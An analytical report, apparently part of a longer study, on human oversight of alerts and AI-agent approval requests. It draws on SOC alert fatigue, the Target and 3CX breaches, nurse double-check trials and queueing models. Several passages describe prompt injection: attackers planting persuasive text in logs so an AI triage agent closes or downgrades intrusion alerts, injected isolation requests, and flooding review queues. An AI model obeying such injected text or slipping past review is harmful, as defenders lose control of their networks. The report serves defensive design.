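The 99% in the title of the study by Alahmadi and colleagues is one interviewee's estimate. A lead analyst at a British monitoring company said 99% of its alarms were false positives and that staff still had to look at them. The researchers did not measure the rate, and practitioners' estimates varied. In a separate survey of 20 SOC staff, one person reported one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, which also implies 99%, while another said 50 in every 200 were legitimate.

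The interviewees also used "false positive" both for false alarms, where the software reports something that didn't happen, and for what one of them called benign triggers, where it correctly detects something that has an innocent explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will raise many accurate alerts at a company that knowingly runs old versions. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This conclusion rests on practitioners' impressions, but it would explain why the survey respondents complained of frequent false positives yet were undecided about whether their detection tools were inadequate.

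The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers matters to an attacker because better detection software would reduce only the false alarms. An analyst has to know that the activity is legitimate to dismiss a benign trigger, so if an intruder imitates routine maintenance, the analyst might dismiss that alert too.

"False positive rate" has a narrower meaning in statistics. Ndichu and colleagues define it as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst labels malicious. If 100 of 10,000 alerts are real and the analyst labels all 10,000 correctly, her false positive rate is zero, even though 99% of the alerts she received were harmless. They describe alert fatigue as a state in which this rate, the share of alerts that nobody investigates, or the fall in accuracy over a shift exceeds what the organization can tolerate. They write the last of these as

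ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

where Q(t) is the analyst's accuracy after t hours of the shift. An organization could calculate this from planted test alerts, but the evidence that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the decline consists of analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports. The lower catch rate late in the sessions of Anthropic's testers is consistent with such a decline.

### Workload

The best measurement of alert volume comes from the SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analyzed 115 million alerts that the center's network monitors raised between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, which works out at roughly eight a day. The center serves more than 17,000 users on thousands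 of servers, and part of its network is open. A closed military network might have fewer alerts and a different mix.

Those were raw alerts, and analysts presumably would not have opened most of them. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026), published by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, has the most recent figures for the queue that analysts face. Fuchs reports that enterprises receive upwards of 3,000 alerts a day, that two-thirds of SOC teams cannot keep pace, and that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The paper argues for adding AI to SOCs, and a company called TandemTrace sponsored it, so Fuchs had a reason to emphasize the overload. The two-thirds figure comes from SANS's own 2025 survey.

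The paper also calculates that an organization with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. That is 750 hours of work, or about 94 eight-hour shifts. Most SOCs have between two and ten full-time analysts, according to The Hacker News' *How AI-Enabled Workflow Automation Can Help SOCs Reduce Burnout* (2025). Ten analysts could spend ten minutes on each of 480 alerts a day, about 11% of the total. If they reviewed half the alerts instead, they would have about two minutes for each.

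Ndichu and colleagues list several shortcuts that teams use to cope with alerts, including blanket rules that suppress whole categories, skimming by severity, and relying too heavily on a tool's severity scores. One security executive quoted by SecurityWeek said most people tune alerts down to a manageable level, which means they may miss some. Tuning down alerts is often the only practical choice, but it resembles the standing approvals of Claude Code's users, because no person sees the alerts from an attacker who stays inside a suppressed category.

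### Target in 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole data on up to 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, including details of 40 million payment cards. The main public account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Committee staff wrote it from press reports and outside analyses before Target finished its forensic examination, so some details may be wrong.

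The attackers entered Target's network on November 12, apparently with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. By November 30 they had infected most of the checkout terminals. That day they installed software on a Target server to send the stolen data out, and a detection product from FireEye reportedly raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the attackers updated that software on December 2 and 3. Target's antivirus program had flagged the same server around November 28.

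According to Alahmadi and colleagues, analysts in Bangalore picked up the FireEye alarm and escalated it to Target's SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Data began to leave the network on December 2. Target officials testified that they learned of the breach on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted them.

The Minneapolis team had about two days to stop the data from leaving. It could have investigated, or let FireEye's product delete the malware automatically, but Target's staff had reportedly switched that function off. The software therefore detected the malware but needed a person to act. This was in effect a confirmation gate on removing the malware, so the attack could succeed without anyone approving anything.

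It isn't clear that alert fatigue was the cause. The FireEye alert carried the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff thought analysts might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Their report doesn't give the number of similar alerts Target received that week, which one would need to judge the decision. Target's finance chief told the committee that the company was asking whether different judgments might have led to different outcomes, according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014).

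Experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also switched off automatic deletion, because the function was known for deleting harmless data and could halt a company's email and web traffic. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), which quotes the Reuters article, also describes the breach at the retailer Neiman Marcus, where the hackers set off almost 60,000 alarms and staff dismissed them as false positives. Many of these repeated alarms were evidence of the attack, and each one may have made the next look more routine.

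### 3CX in 2023

3CX makes telephone software that more than 600,000 organizations use. In March 2023, hackers linked to North Korea got malicious code into 3CX's desktop application, and the company distributed the infected version to customers as an ordinary update. On March 22, customers reported on the company's forum that security software from SentinelOne was flagging the application.

According to *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* (Goodin, 2023), customers soon decided that SentinelOne had made a mistake and created exceptions so that the application could run. Six days after the first report, a 3CX support representative joined the discussion and recommended contacting SentinelOne. One customer replied that 3CX should do that itself. The representative answered that there were hundreds if not thousands of antivirus products and that 3CX couldn't always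 contact their makers. About a day later, the security company CrowdStrike publicly reported the attack.

3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, said such warnings were frequent with internet telephone software, so "we didn't take it that seriously", according to CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. Staff did check the application on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus programs, but none of the programs flagged it. They checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

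That check could reveal very little. SentinelOne had flagged the application for what it did while running, such as injecting code into another process, but the scanners on VirusTotal could not yet recognize this malware. Suppose, for illustration, that they miss new malware 90% of the time and correctly pass clean software 99% of the time. If 3CX initially thought the warning was as likely to be true as false, a clean scan should have lowered the probability that it was true only from 50% to about 48%. Any test that new malware usually passes has this weakness, and repeating it adds almost nothing. Running the application in isolation, as the student did with the Mythos 5 agent's code, would have been a better test.

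Other signs of trustworthiness were equally misleading. The attackers had altered the Mac installer before 3CX signed it, so it had a valid 3CX signature. Apple had also scanned it without finding malware.

Automated defenses did better than people in this case. SentinelOne's software blocked the application for about a week before the attack became public, according to TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack*. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* claims that the company's product also blocked the update. It says the block left call centers unable to work and angered customers, and that the company's own researchers needed almost a day to understand why the product had blocked the update. Some organizations overrode the block. Palo Alto Networks was promoting its product, but the forum posts also show customers overriding correct warnings. Fortinet,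 another security company, says that many of the exceptions customers created were poorly scoped.

People should not always defer to the software. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute pointed out that Microsoft's antivirus product wrongly labeled many Zoom links as malicious that same week. Huntress' *3CX VoIP Software Compromise* explains that the company was protecting about 8,000 machines running 3CX and decided not to isolate them automatically, because doing so could have taken telephone systems offline.

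3CX now runs a forum for antivirus alerts, where its staff promise to contact the company whose product raised the alert. The customer had asked for this in 2023.

### Response times

At Target, a person who took a day to investigate could still have stopped the theft, but intruders now often move faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine's headline on Microsoft's 2026 threat report, AI had cut the time attackers need after the first break-in to minutes. This trend is based on attacks Microsoft has seen, and a careful spy may still prefer to stay quiet for months. But defenders have to plan for fast intruders, because slow ones can be caught later.

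The time available to respond to an intrusion can run out while a request waits in a queue. If an officer spends two minutes on each request and 15 are ahead of the important one, she reaches it after half an hour. An enemy can also lengthen the queue by setting off harmless alarms before the real intrusion. A faster approval screen would help a little, but putting requests about critical machines first would help more, provided the agent can't choose the order.

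Software could also impose a mild restriction immediately and ask a person about the rest. For example, it could block a suspect server's outside connections but not its internal ones, and lift the block after 20 minutes unless an officer extended it. This would restrict a real intruder without waiting for anyone and limit the damage from a false report, although 20 minutes might be enough for an enemy who needed an outage at a particular moment.

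### When the enemy can trigger the response

The case for automatic response depends on three quantities. Let p be the probability that an alert is true, L the additional loss if the software waits for a person, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine. Acting at once has the lower expected cost when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + L)

As an illustration, suppose that for an office workstation C is 1 and L is 20, because an infection there could spread. Automatic isolation is then worthwhile if at least 5% of such alerts are true. For a server that carries air-defense data, C might be 50. With the same L, at least 71% of the alerts would have to be true, so one rule for all machines would be a mistake.

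An adversary can also lower p. An alert that has been right 90% of the time against criminals may be far less reliable against an enemy who knows that it triggers a shutdown and has a reason to forge it. The enemy would concentrate on forging alerts for machines with a high C, where a false isolation does the most harm.

Triggering an alert can be easy. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a retailer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Automatically blocking the source of each alarm would have blocked the retailer's own customers. An enemy could trigger false alarms on purpose by sending such phrases through a system the defender relies on, without having to fool an AI model.

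So an organization that requires human approval may lose its network while the request waits, and one that drops the requirement gives its enemy a way to shut down machines. Neither choice is right in every case. Industrial control systems already follow a compromise from the NIST guidance mentioned earlier, which lets software carry out only containment actions that operators have vetted.

Military commanders could use the same approach, known as pre-authorized response. A standing order might let software isolate up to ten office workstations at a time, each after two separate sensors had detected malware on it. For a server, the order might let the software restrict only outside connections. The commander would set these rules calmly, with advice from the people who run the machines, and the software would apply them in seconds.

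Patriot's automatic mode, also a form of pre-authorization, shows how such an order can go wrong. The Army took the mode from a system designed for a sky without friendly aircraft. Playbooks become outdated in a similar way. If someone moves the air-defense feed to an ordinary machine, an old order may still allow software to isolate that machine. To prevent this, the order would have to depend on what a machine currently does, according to records the agent can't alter, and expire unless the commander renewed it. A command would also have good reason to keep the details secret, since an enemy who knew them would know what to forge.

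### AI triage agents

Many vendors now offer AI agents that sort alerts, investigate them and write up the result for an analyst. These agents could plausibly save a great deal of time, because they can gather the logs for every alert, including the half that nobody opens. There is much less evidence on how they affect accuracy.

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening, 20 of them on large language models and other generative AI. They found that only a small subset had evidence from production or field use, and that the literature as a whole had persistent gaps in operational testing and resistance to attack. The few stronger studies include peer-reviewed trials with analysts involved. Ndichu and colleagues put a randomized trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff, in a separate category for vendor and preprint evidence. An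 earlier review, *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2025), criticized the field's over-reliance on proprietary datasets, which outsiders can't use to check the results.

Ndichu and colleagues regard a 2025 survey of alert fatigue by Tariq and colleagues, published in ACM Computing Surveys, as the closest to their own. It organizes the research around automation, augmentation and collaboration, or roughly whether software handles alerts alone, assists the analyst, or shares the work with her. The difference matters for injection attacks because an agent that closes alerts alone can hide an intrusion without asking anyone, whereas the analyst can still disagree with an agent that only collects evidence.

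People are an imperfect standard to compare the agents with. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from their own network and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were correct in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. Because all 12 came from one SOC, the figure for analysts in general could be quite different. The 83% also doesn't show how many true attacks they would have missed, since an analyst could do well overall by recognizing harmless alarms.

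The missing justifications may be a bigger concern for oversight. Some expert judgment is hard to put into words, so a poor explanation doesn't prove the analyst guessed. But reviewing an AI agent largely means judging its explanation, and an analyst who can't say why an alarm is false may struggle to notice that the agent's reason is wrong. The agent's explanation will usually be fluent and complete, which could make it more persuasive than the analyst's hunch.

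It is uncertain how much analysts over-trust these agents, but their existing habits suggest a risk. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 47% of respondents said they processed alerts according to severity rating. Interviewees also said they started with the tools they considered reliable. If an AI agent assigns the rating, an attacker can manipulate it into marking an intrusion as minor, and busy analysts may not get to the alert.

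Pandey and Bhujang showed with their small model that the attacker can place the persuasive text in the log entry that raised the alert. A confirmation gate doesn't protect against this, because closing an alert usually needs no approval. An organization could ask analysts to recheck a random sample of the alerts an agent has closed, without seeing the agent's verdict. If an agent closed 4,000 alerts a day, checking 2% of them for ten minutes each would take about 13 hours a day. The sample would have a 2% chance of including an intrusion that produced a single alert, and about an 18% chance of including at least one alert from an intrusion that produced ten. It would make sense to check every closed alert about critical machines and sample the rest.

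The number of agents will also grow. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), part of its Black Hat security conference coverage, predicts that enterprises will deploy them by the thousands. If each agent's actions produce more alerts and approval requests, triage agents might shorten one queue while other agents lengthen another.

### Neglect and consent

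Alert fatigue is imperfect evidence about approval prompts, because a tired analyst ignores an alert that needs action, while a tired reviewer approves a request that needs permission. Both have learned that the items they see are nearly always harmless, and both get rid of them in the easiest way, which depends on how the system works.

| Situation | Result if the person does nothing | Easiest way to clear it | Likely error |
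|---|---|---|---|
| Target's malware alert, automatic deletion off | The malware stays | Ignore the alert | Neglect |
| 3CX application blocked by security software | Telephones stay unavailable | Create an exception | Consent |
| Coding agent's permission prompt | The work stops | Approve | Consent |
| Login request the user didn't start | The login fails | Ignore the request | Usually none |

The 3CX case connects the two kinds of fatigue, because both the company's staff and its customers believed the warning was false. The staff neglected it, while the customers gave consent because their security software had already blocked something they needed.

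If an AI agent's isolation request appears in a long queue and nothing happens until the officer opens it, she may neglect it. An injected request would then fail, but so would a legitimate request to isolate a real intruder. If the request fills her screen until she answers, she is more likely to approve it, as Anthropic's testers did. An officer who fears blame for outages may instead refuse requests about important servers out of habit. This would protect those servers from false isolations but leave real infections running.

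The low catch rates in the coding experiment therefore apply most directly to prompts that interrupt the reviewer's work. A headquarters that queues requests would also have to measure how many legitimate ones expire unread. Otherwise, reviewers would look vigilant even if attacks were blocked only because nobody answered the requests.

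## Double checks of medication by a second nurse

Hospital nurses, like security analysts, make many similar decisions while busy and interrupted. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check the drug and dose before a patient receives a medicine that could do serious harm. Researchers have watched thousands of these double checks and planted errors to see which ones nurses catch. The second check often adds less protection than one might expect. A likely reason is that the second nurse usually knows the first nurse's answer before starting.

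In an independent check, the second nurse works out the answer before she learns what the first one got. If she sees or hears the first nurse's answer and then confirms it, the check is primed. *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organization, gives an example of priming. A nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" Her colleague now expects 5 units and may see 5 even if the syringe holds 50, an error caused by confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects.

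*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and look at her colleague's verification only after finishing her own.

### One infusion rate, checked two ways

A fatal error at a Canadian cancer center in 2006 shows how a wrong answer can survive a second check. According to ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), a 43-year-old woman was due to receive 5,250 mg of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, from a portable pump over four days. Her nurse had to convert that dose into a pump rate in milliliters per hour. The published rates imply a concentration of about 45.6 mg per milliliter, so the correct calculation is

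5,250 mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.6 mg/mL ≈ 1.2 mL/h

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8. This seemed to match the pharmacy's label, which gave 28.8 mL as the amount for a whole day, with the hourly rate in parentheses after it. A second nurse, who was on the way to another task and couldn't find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper and confirmed the setting. The pump delivered four days' worth of the drug in four hours, and the patient died three weeks later.

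ISMP Canada concluded that the double check was not truly independent. If the second nurse sees 28.8 on the pump before calculating the rate and also forgets to divide by 24, she gets the same number and is reassured. If she gets 1.2, she may doubt her own arithmetic and turn to the label, where the first number she finds is 28.8. In an independent check, she would calculate the rate from the order and write it down before looking at the pump. If she wrote 1.2, the two nurses would have to explain the difference before starting the infusion.

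Even an independent check might have failed here. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise within one person, such as a slip in arithmetic, from errors with an outside cause, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but can easily be misled by the same label. A planted premise works like the label, because the enemy puts it where every reviewer will look. At Bybit, one false web page deceived three separate signers.

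A rough estimate would have exposed the error, even if neither nurse repeated the calculation. At nearly 30 mL an hour, the bag would be empty in about four hours instead of 96. The pump didn't show how long the infusion would last, although it had the data to calculate this. If it had displayed "ends at 6:30 this evening", either nurse might have noticed the problem.

The cancer center removed the daily figure from its labels and added a third check. ISMP Canada also recommended redesigning pumps to reject an excessive rate, as cars were redesigned to make drivers press the brake before shifting into gear.

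### Checks on nine hospital wards

Johanna Westbrook, a health-safety researcher at Macquarie University in Sydney, led the study *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' records with the patients' charts to find errors.

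Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent one for 1.0%, or 36 doses. The remaining 6.5% had an incomplete check or none. A second nurse therefore usually checked the dose, but almost never independently, even though the policy explained independent checking in detail and included a flow chart.

Many nurses may not think the second check needs to be independent. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Checking together is quicker to arrange and feels cooperative, and a nurse who insists on checking independently might seem to distrust her colleague.

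Where the policy required a double check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 doses that didn't. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, double-checking was associated with 11% lower odds of an error, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study found no benefit from primed checks over single checks, although it can't rule out a modest one. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because this group included only 36 of them.

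Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. That doesn't include the time the first nurse spent looking for someone to help.

Checks that nurses chose to make had better results. For another 1,577 doses, of products such as vitamins and skin creams, policy allowed nurses to choose whether to request a double check, and they did so 26% of the time. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with these checks and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a check. Almost all of these checks were also primed, so a primed check may still help when a nurse has a specific doubt.

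However, the nurses decided which doses to check. They were more likely to ask for a second check when they weren't also doing something else, and a nurse who is concentrating on one task may make fewer mistakes anyway, so the study could overestimate the benefit of checking. On the other hand, inexperienced nurses asked more often. If they asked because a dose was difficult, the study could underestimate the benefit. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, experience and other recorded factors, but they couldn't adjust for how careful or uncertain each nurse was at the time. To remove that problem, a study would have to assign the second checks at random.

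### A randomized trial of independent checks

In March 2026, Westbrook's group published a randomized trial of properly independent checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. Each pair gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, and the researchers randomized the order and the sets. Across 1,160 doses, the nurses had 640 opportunities to detect a planted error.

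| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

A ratio above 1 favors the double check. Overall, the second nurse helped, but less than expected. A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors. If two nurses each missed errors at that rate, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11% of the errors, and together they would catch about 89%. The pairs caught 77.7%, so the second nurse added roughly half of the expected improvement.

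Some of the shortfall probably arose because certain errors are hard for everyone to catch. Another cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which people make less effort on a shared task because they expect someone else to find what they miss. Early-career nurses detected 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. The second nurse had not yet done anything, so just knowing that someone would check afterward seems to have made the first nurse less careful.

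Pairs of nurses caught more planted errors in this trial than nurses checking alone, but Westbrook's summary for hospital managers could give the wrong impression. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), she writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs than when checking alone. That figure therefore seems to compare individual nurses' performance in the two conditions. Each nurse can become less careful in a pair while the two together still catch more errors than one nurse alone.

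The difference between experienced and early-career nurses is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from a secondary analysis of a fairly small trial. The reason for it is also unclear, though experienced nurses did worse than junior nurses when checking alone and so had more room to improve. If the same pattern held among duty officers, pairing two junior officers might add little, and a senior officer might need a second check as much as anyone.

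The simulations also had roughly one opportunity for error for every two doses, so the nurses had more reason to stay alert than an officer who sees one bad request in a thousand. Independent double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and Westbrook reports that nurses overwhelmingly considered it unworkable on a busy ward.

### Visible errors and errors of judgment

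An earlier trial suggests that the value of a second person depends on the type of error. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single or double checks while they treated a simulated patient. The researchers planted a wrong vial and a wrong weight-based dose.

All the pairs in the double-check group noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% in the single-check group. The wrong dose was noticed by 33% of the pairs, and the rest gave it. In the single-check group, 9% noticed it. Anyone who read the vial could see that the name was wrong, but finding the dose error required doing the calculation.

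The trial was too small for precise estimates. The dose figures represent seven pairs out of 21 and two out of 22. The two groups also gave different drugs, which might have affected how careful the nurses were. Some second nurses made things worse by rushing a colleague or reassuring one who had correctly suspected a problem.

In a simulation of outpatient chemotherapy that ISMP cites, ten nurses checked a colleague's infusion pumps with an old checklist and a new one. Detection of wrong-patient errors rose from 15% to 80% with the new checklist, which included a specific instruction to compare the patient's wristband with the drug label. The new checklist also included a reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, given everything the nurses knew, but they detected none of the clinically inappropriate orders with either checklist.

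The designers had also tried to make the check more independent by having nurses copy the settings from the pump before comparing them with the order, so that the order wouldn't influence what they read on the screen. This didn't improve detection of pump errors. The designers suspected that they had only moved the confirmation bias to the next step, when nurses compared the copied values with the order and expected them to match. Copying the settings didn't require the second nurse to work out the correct values herself.

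An approval screen that asks "Are you sure this isolation is appropriate?" is much like the general reminder that had no effect. Asking the officer to name the systems that depend on the server would probably be better, because that question has a definite answer that she has to find.

### Which medicines should need a second nurse

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed research published up to October 2018 and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors or harm. They included 13 studies but rated only three as good quality, and one of those three measured only whether nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

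The other two good studies were the trial by Douglass and colleagues and a Finnish study of 1,058 doses. In the Finnish study, double-checked doses had 56% lower odds of an error, but nurses were not randomly assigned to double-check. Koyama and colleagues counted the Douglass trial as showing no significant association because its confidence intervals were wide.

In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, ISMP argued that a lack of strong evidence is no reason to abandon the practice, and that all seven studies that tested the effect on errors had found fewer with double checks. That is some evidence, but problems in two of the studies weaken it. In one, nurses reported their own errors in the double-check group while researchers searched the records in the other, so the method favored double checks. In another, 9 of 10 errors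 reached the patient with double checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks, so double checks did not appear to stop errors more reliably.

ISMP advises hospitals to require independent double checks only for a few especially dangerous tasks, such as setting up an intravenous infusion of insulin, heparin or chemotherapy, and not for every high-risk drug or every child. A mistake with one of these infusions can kill, so even an imperfect check may be worth several minutes. Nurses are also more likely to have time to do each check properly if fewer are required.

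ISMP also cites studies in which independent checks caught 95% of errors. In those studies, pharmacy staff checked dispensed medicines or medication carts, so the results probably don't apply to a busy bedside. But in one of the studies, neither workload nor time on shift reduced the detection rate. This suggests people can check reliably when checking is part of their planned work rather than an interruption.

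Westbrook argues against universal double checks because they take time nurses could spend on something more valuable. The hospital in her 2020 study spent an estimated A$2.7 million a year on the second nurses' time. Double checks also interrupt the second nurse's work, which can cause new mistakes, and make patients wait longer for pain relief or antibiotics.

Frequent checks can also become superficial. In the survey *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, 28% of nurses agreed that the double check is often a superficial routine, and nearly half acknowledged that both colleagues sometimes make the same error. Yet only 7% thought they did too many checks. Nurses may support the checks partly because they have caught errors this way, but a second signature also spreads the blame if something goes wrong.

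Westbrook also cites an American pediatric intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk medicines. Researchers followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, deaths or length of stay. This is encouraging, but a study of one unit could easily miss a small rise in the very rare disasters that ISMP's selective checks are meant to prevent.

Westbrook and ISMP agree that double-checking everything is wasteful. They disagree mainly about who should choose which tasks are checked. Westbrook would let nurses decide when they need a second opinion, while ISMP would have hospitals choose the tasks through a formal risk analysis. The results for voluntary checks give Westbrook's approach some support. But it works better against honest mistakes than against attacks, because an officer has no reason to doubt a false premise that an attacker has planted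 well. A headquarters should therefore decide in advance which machines always require an independent check, and let officers add others when they have doubts.

A five-year British research program described by Halligan (2025) may provide better evidence from hospitals. The program began in January 2025 and will test whether hospitals can safely reduce double-checking. It includes a trial that will introduce single checks to different groups at different times.

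### Barcode scanning

Barcode scanning replaces part of the second nurse's work. The nurse giving the medicine scans it and the patient's wristband, and software compares them with the electronic order. If the medicine is for another patient, the software warns the nurse, however tired or distracted she is. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices considers scanning more reliable than a manual double check for confirming the drug, the dose and the patient.

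In the study where 9 of 10 errors got past double checks, 4 of 12 errors reached patients when barcode scanning was used. These numbers are small, and the 12 rural hospitals studied may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with ISMP's view.

Scanning doesn't help when the electronic order is wrong, because the medicine will still match the order. It also wouldn't have prevented the fluorouracil death, because the right patient had the right bag and the error was in the pump setting. ISMP thinks an independent check at the bedside may be the best option for pump settings.

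Koyama and colleagues also warn that workarounds often reduce the benefit of scanning. For example, a nurse might scan a spare copy of a wristband at a desk because the scanner's cable doesn't reach the bed. The software would then check the medicine against the right record, but nobody would have confirmed who was in the bed.

An automated check of isolation commands against the list of protected servers would likewise spare the officer's attention, but it would accept a false entry in the list.

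### An independent check of an agent's request

An approval prompt such as "Server 14 is infected. Isolate it?" is a primed check. The agent is in the first nurse's position, and the officer sees its answer before forming her own. The prompt may also include the agent's evidence, which is like the first nurse pointing to the 28.8 on the label.

To make the check independent, the approval software would have to withhold the agent's claim at first:

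1. The software shows the officer only the identity of the machine, taken from the command that is waiting to run.
2. The officer finds out what the machine does and what depends on it. She asks the people who run it or looks at traffic records that the agent can't change, and writes down her answer.
3. She looks for signs of infection on a sensor that doesn't share the agent's logs, and records whether she would isolate the machine.
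4. The software reveals the agent's request and evidence. If her conclusion differs from the agent's, the isolation doesn't go ahead until someone has explained why.

In the running example, the officer would learn in the second step that the server carries air-defense data, before the agent could describe it as an ordinary machine. Her source has to be current, because an old inventory would not show a feed that an injected instruction had already moved.

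The third step tests the claim of an infection. If the second sensor showed nothing unusual, it might have missed an infection, but the officer would have a conflict between two sources to investigate.

The software would have to enforce the order of the steps, because the nurses in Sydney turned nearly all their independent checks into primed ones despite a clear policy. Software can hide information from an officer more easily than two nurses standing at a medicine cart can hide it from each other. An officer in a hurry could still type "unknown" to reveal the agent's answer, so her commander would need to review how often she did that.

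Complete independence is probably impossible. Koyama and colleagues note that a nurse always knows whose work she is checking, and her opinion of that colleague can influence her. Similarly, if the software asks an officer about one server, the officer will guess that the agent has found something wrong with it. The software could occasionally ask about servers that the agent hadn't flagged, so that each question revealed less. This would also show how often officers report an infection on a healthy machine, but the extra questions would take time from real requests.

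A second officer could repeat the check, but the 2026 trial suggests that both might then make less effort. It would be better to make one responsible for finding out what the server does and the other for deciding whether it is infected, so that neither could assume the other had covered her part.

Nobody appears to have measured how long such a check would take. If it took 6.4 minutes, the average for a nurse's double check, one officer could complete about nine an hour. She could answer about 220 conventional prompts an hour at the median speed in the study by Hossain and colleagues. If two requests an hour concerned protected servers, checking them independently would take about 13 minutes of each hour, and longer if the server's crew were slow to answer the phone. An officer would have time to do this for a short list of critical machines, but not for every workstation.

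## How much a human gate catches at high volume

Suppose AI agents at a headquarters send the duty officers 5,000 approval requests a day, and an enemy has injected 5 of them. Both numbers are invented, although a unit that met the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would make 5,000 in five hours. The review times and error rates come from the studies of approval screens, coding agents and nurses. The results illustrate how these quantities interact and don't predict how any real headquarters would perform.

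### Staffing and delay

People who used the consent ledger, the best of the four screens that Hossain and colleagues tested, took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing 5,000 requests a day would take about 46 hours, which would require six officers working eight-hour shifts without a break. The actual time would probably be higher, because a few slow decisions pull the average above the median. If every request got an independent check lasting 6.4 minutes, the average for a nurse's double check, the total would be about 533 hours a day and require 67 officers.

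A headquarters would need spare capacity on top of that, because requests arrive irregularly and an officer can't save idle time for a later burst. If two officers are on duty around the clock and split the requests evenly, each receives about 104 an hour and can clear 108. If 20 requests pile up for one of them, that backlog shrinks by only about four an hour and lasts nearly five hours. With three officers, each would receive 69 an hour and could clear the same backlog in about half an hour.

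Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard queueing formula to people who review AI output:

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

W is the average wait before a review begins, ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and c measures how much review times vary. If c is 1, a common assumption, the middle term is also 1. With m at 33 seconds, the waits are:

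| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 seconds |
| 80% | 2.2 minutes |
| 90% | 5 minutes |
| 96% | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 55 minutes |

The two officers would be busy 96% of the time. A third officer would bring that down to 64% and the wait to about a minute. Sharing one queue would shorten the waits, but they would still climb steeply as the officers neared full occupation. The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. A real intrusion would trigger many at once, which would make the waits longer.

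A long queue also gives officers a reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one item delays all the others, so an efficient reviewer responds to congestion by checking fewer items and spending less time on each. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, but it means an enemy who floods the queue could reduce scrutiny even if the officers behaved sensibly.

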